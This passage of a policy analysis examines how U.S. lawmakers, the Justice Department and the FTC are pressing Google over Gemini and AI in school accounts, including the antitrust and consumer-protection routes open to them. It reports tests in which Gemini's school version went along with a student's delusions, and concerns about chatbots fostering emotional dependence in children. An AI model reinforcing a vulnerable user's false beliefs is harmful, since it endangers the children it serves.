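Hawley's investigation in 2025 came closest to compelling Google to answer. Three parents had testified about harm to children who used chatbots, and the subcommittee told companies it expected their "full cooperation", according to Office of Sen. Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). The companies included Google, according to CADE's *Senate expands AI chatbot probe* (2025). The subcommittee wanted internal research, risk assessments, records of harmful incidents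 and figures on how much children used the chatbots by day and by night. Hawley's letter used the words "please produce", although CADE writes that the subcommittee "ordered" the companies to produce the material. Committees usually start with a request and issue a subpoena only if they need to.

That investigation was about chatbots in general. In their letter to Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, the senators asked how AI affects students' achievement, teachers' preparation and special education (Office of Sen. Blunt Rochester, 2026). Their request was about schools but not Google in particular. The auditor mostly examines government programmes and has little power over a private company's records, but it could still produce independent evidence about American schools, which is scarce.

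A company can also answer a letter without providing what the lawmakers asked for. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about security failures. Both companies replied, but the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that neither had been open enough and that OpenAI had withheld the computer logs the members had requested. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* reports that House Democrats also wanted the companies' chief executives to testify but, as the minority, needed the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to agree.

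### Nine questions from Hawley and Blumenthal

Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and asked for answers by 2 November. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, Blumenthal's office accused Google of forcing AI into classrooms while "children are paying the price".

The fullest account of the letter comes from a Taiwanese reporter, 吳 (2026), in *美國參議員質疑 Google 校園 AI 恐影響學童身心發展*. The senators cited a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which found that some students had come to depend on AI both emotionally and for their schoolwork. The newspaper also reported that Google's own researchers had warned that AI could harm children's thinking and emotions. The senators wanted to know:

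- what Google knew about these risks
- why it made AI a default feature on school devices
- how much it spent on promoting AI to schools, and what teachers and families had told it
- whether its classroom AI had ever encouraged a minor to do something harmful, fostered emotional dependence or missed signs of suicidal thoughts
- what it does to prevent inappropriate emotional exchanges between children and its chatbot

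The lawmakers also raised the case of a Maryland teenager who, they wrote, was hospitalized after relying too heavily on Google's AI. Unlike Common Sense Media's test results, this is a report of harm to a real child. However, the teenager may have turned to the chatbot because they were already unwell, and it is unclear whether they were using a school account.

The question about internal warnings matters most to the parents' lawsuit because their failure-to-warn claim depends partly on what Google knew. A newspaper's account of what researchers said is a useful lead, but the researchers' own emails or reports would be much better evidence.

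Within a day or so, Google said publicly that it develops its products with educators and leaves decisions about using them to teachers and administrators. It added that it had designed Gemini not to behave like a companion or simulate intimacy with minors, and had trained it to steer users towards objective information instead of reinforcing false beliefs. Google also cited a one-click route to crisis support and the $30 million that its philanthropic arm will give crisis hotlines over three years.

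In August, Google turned on the Gemini tab and left administrators to turn it off, which is hard to reconcile with its point about leaving decisions to schools. Its claim about false beliefs also conflicts with Common Sense Media's tests, in which the school version of Gemini went along with a student's delusions. Those tests date from January or earlier, so Google may have improved the chatbot since. The hotline money is welcome, but it is not evidence that Gemini recognises when a child needs a hotline.

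The response, as 吳 reports it, includes no marketing figures and doesn't address the researchers' warnings. Google may have sent the senators fuller answers by their deadline, but neither side appears to have published any.

On 3 November, the day after the deadline, Google announced its plan to turn its AI tools off by default. The senators' question about defaults may have influenced this decision, but the moratoriums in New York and Los Angeles probably had more influence.

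### Markey's letter about Search

Markey, who helped write the federal children's privacy law COPPA, objected to the rest of that announcement. Six days later, he wrote to Pichai and demanded that Google stop making schools accept AI if they want Search. According to CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026), he argued that the policy puts schools in an "impossible position". The article mistakenly describes the policy as blocking Search for student accounts without apps such as Google Classroom, but the condition concerns the AI inside Search.

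Markey asked whether Google would let schools switch off AI features and chatbots while keeping Search. He also requested any research or tests on the safety of Google's AI and its effects on students' mental health, according to EconoTimes' *Markey Asks Alphabet to Keep Google Search Separate From School AI Controls* (2026).

Google did not immediately respond when CBS News asked about the letter. The company says it can't separate Search from AI, so its answer to Markey's main question is presumably no.

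Google would find the request for research harder to refuse on technical grounds. In July it said its own tests of AI in Search had produced better responses than Common Sense Media's tests had, so it has results it could share. Schools would learn more from even a summary of failure rates by age group than from anything Google has published about these features.

### The request to the Justice Department and the FTC

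Casar led the December letter with fellow Democrats Becca Balint of Vermont and Pramila Jayapal of Washington. According to *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation* (Charles, 2026), they want the Justice Department to find out whether Google is using its search monopoly to strengthen its position in AI and to protect that monopoly from competitors. They want the FTC to examine how large technology companies affect students and whether those companies have treated students unfairly or deceptively or broken privacy rules.

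In a passage quoted by ABC News, the lawmakers say Google is using its dominance in search to "leap-frog" companies that sell AI tutoring and other educational software. They accuse it of "forcing Guided Learning into Google Classroom and onto millions of students' computers". A tying claim is weak if the objecting schools want no AI at all. Evidence that tutoring companies are losing schools to Google would strengthen it.

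The members' account of the policy is partly wrong, because schools will be able to refuse the AI in Classroom. Their argument would be stronger if they concentrated on Search. On the day of Google's announcement, DuckDuckGo's chief executive, Gabriel Weinberg, offered to help schools set up its search engine, according to EconoTimes. If many schools accept, Google has less power over them than the members think.

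The members also say Google admits it is still refining Guided Learning, and argue that it is therefore "using taxpayer dollars to treat K-12 students as guinea pigs". The Berkeley parent in the lawsuit made the same comparison. Google has said it would test Guided Learning in Search at selected schools before offering it more widely. That is more careful than releasing it everywhere at once, and almost all software changes after release. The members' objection is stronger if the selected schools don't tell parents about the test, or if Google doesn't measure what students learn.

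The point about taxpayers is weaker because Google charges schools nothing extra for Gemini's basic features. Public money goes mainly to the laptops, any paid software and the staff time to manage them.

On the same day, Balint, Casar and Jayapal asked Pichai to let students use Search without AI. They also asked what data Google's school tools collect and how the company protects students from cognitive decline, emotional dependence and poorer academic performance. Some incoming members of Congress also wrote to Google, according to the opening of Balint's news release, carried by Targeted News Service.

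Jayapal had been making the antitrust argument for some time. In September 2025, after Judge Amit Mehta declined to break up Google, she and the other chairs of the Monopoly Busters Caucus complained that his decision "allows Google to stay a monopoly". They called on the Justice Department to appeal (Office of Rep. Jayapal, *Monopoly Busters Caucus Chairs Call Google Monopolization Remedies*, 2025), which it later did.

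Lawmakers have asked for an investigation of AI answers in search engines before. In September 2024, Senator Amy Klobuchar and seven other Democrats asked both agencies to consider whether such features break antitrust law by summarising or repeating other publishers' material, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Democrats ran both agencies then, and Lina Khan, who now criticises Google's school policy, chaired the FTC.

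### What the Justice Department could do

The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. Section 1 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, which can include tying. Section 2 prohibits a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by illegitimate means. The department told a House committee chairman that it was relying on both sections in its suit over Google's advertising technology.

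Before it sues, the department can issue civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. It could ask Google for its engineers' estimates of what a version of Search without AI would involve. It could also ask tutoring companies whether they had lost schools since August, and districts whether they had seriously considered another search engine. The parents' lawyers could seek the same information only if their case survives long enough, and they would have to show why it is relevant to their claims.

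The department can't order Google to change Search. It would have to win in court or negotiate a settlement. It has an advantage over a new plaintiff because it has already persuaded Judge Mehta that Google has an illegal search monopoly, though Google has appealed. The department could also ask Mehta to change his existing order to cover schools. That might be quicker than a new suit, but Google would object that the trial was about default deals with phone and browser companies, not AI in classrooms.

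### What the FTC could do

The FTC also has antitrust powers, because the law that created it prohibits "unfair methods of competition". But the FTC and the Justice Department try not to investigate the same conduct, and the Justice Department has handled the search case. It was therefore sensible for the members to focus their request to the FTC on consumer protection.

The same law bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. A deceptive practice misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

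The FTC would have an easier task than the parents in one respect, because it can act on an injury that is likely but hasn't happened yet, and it doesn't need a family with standing to sue. Students also can't easily avoid an AI Overview when their school uses Google Search. Google would reply that schools can block Search, and the FTC would have to weigh any harm against the help students get from the AI. Like the parents, the FTC would need better evidence of how often real children are harmed.

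The closest precedent may be the FTC's case against Epic Games over *Fortnite*. In 2022 the FTC alleged that turning on voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers was an unfair practice, and Epic agreed in a settlement to change its settings. That case supports a complaint about the Gemini tab, which Google turned on for students in August. But *Fortnite*'s chat connected children to strangers, some of whom bullied or harassed them, and the FTC would have to identify a comparable danger in Gemini.

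A deception case looks harder to make. Google says it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms, which is doubtful in the case of the AI in Search. But Google has said openly that schools can't have Search without AI, so few administrators could claim that it misled them. The FTC would have a stronger case if it found that Google had broken a specific promise, such as the one not to train its AI on students' Gemini conversations.

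The FTC is already using these consumer protection powers against AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

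The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet and six other companies about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies test for and limit harm to children. The FTC could build on that study by asking about school accounts.

An FTC settlement could require Google to adopt safer defaults and undergo regular outside assessments. Such requirements often last 20 years. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, but it can seek penalties for violations of COPPA.

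### Whether the agencies will act

Neither agency appears to have answered the members. The members wrote only days ago, and both agencies often keep investigations confidential, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that neither is investigating.

Both agencies have some political reason not to investigate. The members who wrote to them are Democrats, and the agencies answer to President Trump, who removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. The following month he signed an executive order promoting AI in schools, and Google was among the companies that pledged to support the effort. An investigation into how Google brought AI into classrooms could therefore embarrass the White House as well as the company.

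Democrats have also questioned how the Justice Department makes antitrust decisions. In April 2026, they asked its internal watchdog to look into seven cases in which companies got better outcomes after hiring advisers close to the administration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Democrats Pressure DOJ Watchdog to Probe Antitrust Cases* (2026). The department's antitrust chief, Gail Slater, had been forced out in February after reported clashes with other political appointees. If political connections do influence the department's decisions, it may not judge the lawmakers' request to investigate Google on the strength of their arguments.

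However, the first Trump administration brought the search case against Google in 2020, and the current one is asking the appeals court for tougher remedies. Republicans have also criticised AI companies over children. Hawley said in March that Congress should quickly ban chatbots from targeting minors, and Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (2026) describes him as breaking with his party on AI. In a letter, the Republican chairman of the Senate's education committee raised the suicides of teenagers who had used AI and asked Pichai about the safety of chatbots (Cassidy, 2025). Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, signed the request for a study of AI in schools with two Democrats, according to Capitol Releases.

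These Republicans are worried mainly about children's safety rather than Google's power over schools, so an FTC inquiry into safety and privacy is more likely than a new antitrust case. The FTC could add Google's school products to its current work, whereas the Justice Department would need a new theory of harm while it is busy with the search appeal. An antitrust investigation of the school policy looks unlikely before the policy takes effect in 2027.

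### Subpoenas from January

Democrats take over both houses when the new Congress meets on 3 January. House Democrats will then be able to call hearings without a Republican Speaker's permission, and House committee chairs can usually issue subpoenas on their own. Senate chairs often need a committee vote or the agreement of the senior member from the other party. Hawley will lose the chairmanship of his subcommittee, but Blumenthal was the senior Democrat on the Senate's main investigative subcommittee in 2025 and would be a natural choice to lead it. If he becomes chair, he will be well placed to ask his nine questions again and to back them with a subpoena.

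Google would find a congressional subpoena hard to resist. Courts rarely block one if it relates to a subject on which Congress could legislate, and AI in schools clearly qualifies. Criminal prosecution for contempt would depend on Trump's Justice Department, but the Senate can sue a private company to enforce a subpoena. In 2016 it voted 96–0 to sue the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising site, and a judge ordered him to comply.

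Siskel, McQuaid and Le (2026), three lawyers who advise companies under investigation, expect committees to use this power often. In *Corporate leaders should prepare for a new era of congressional scrutiny*, they argue that investigations will be one of the Democrats' main ways to pursue their policies, because Trump can veto their bills. They say the letters lawmakers have already sent are the best guide to where committees will begin, because the lawmakers' staff have done the groundwork, and they name children's online safety as a likely subject for AI companies. Their firm earns money from companies that fear investigations, but their reasoning is sound, and it suggests that Google should expect to hear from Congress again.

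Calls to investigate Google will compete with other issues for lawmakers' attention. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the technology investigations that members say they want. As of its 24 November update, the five most recent entries were all about the chipmaker Nvidia. Members were demanding answers about its export controls and the reinstatement of its chief executive, which involve national security and the president.

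Committees are also short of staff. They employ just over half as many people as at their peak in the early 1990s, according to *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026). Lenhart thinks this is one reason that so many "investigations" amount to a letter, a press release and a hearing designed to do well on TikTok. A committee that wanted to find out why Google turned on the Gemini tab in August would need staff to read thousands of internal messages and interview the people who wrote them.

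A serious investigation could help the parents even though Congress can't order Google to remove Gemini. A committee can publish the documents it obtains, and the parents' lawyers could use them to decide whom to question and what to request. Siskel and colleagues also warn companies that congressional investigations can lead to action by state regulators. Documents showing that Google had ignored its researchers' warnings would hurt it in court, but evidence of careful testing by age group would support its defence.

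New York City's council may hold a hearing before Congress does. Charles reports that Shekar Krishnan, a council member, said on 1 December that he and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had written to Google and that the council would hold an oversight hearing. The council can also issue subpoenas, but it would have more difficulty than Congress enforcing one against a company based in California. It could more easily question the city's own school officials, including about how they plan to keep AI out of Search in elementary and middle schools once Google's new policy begins.
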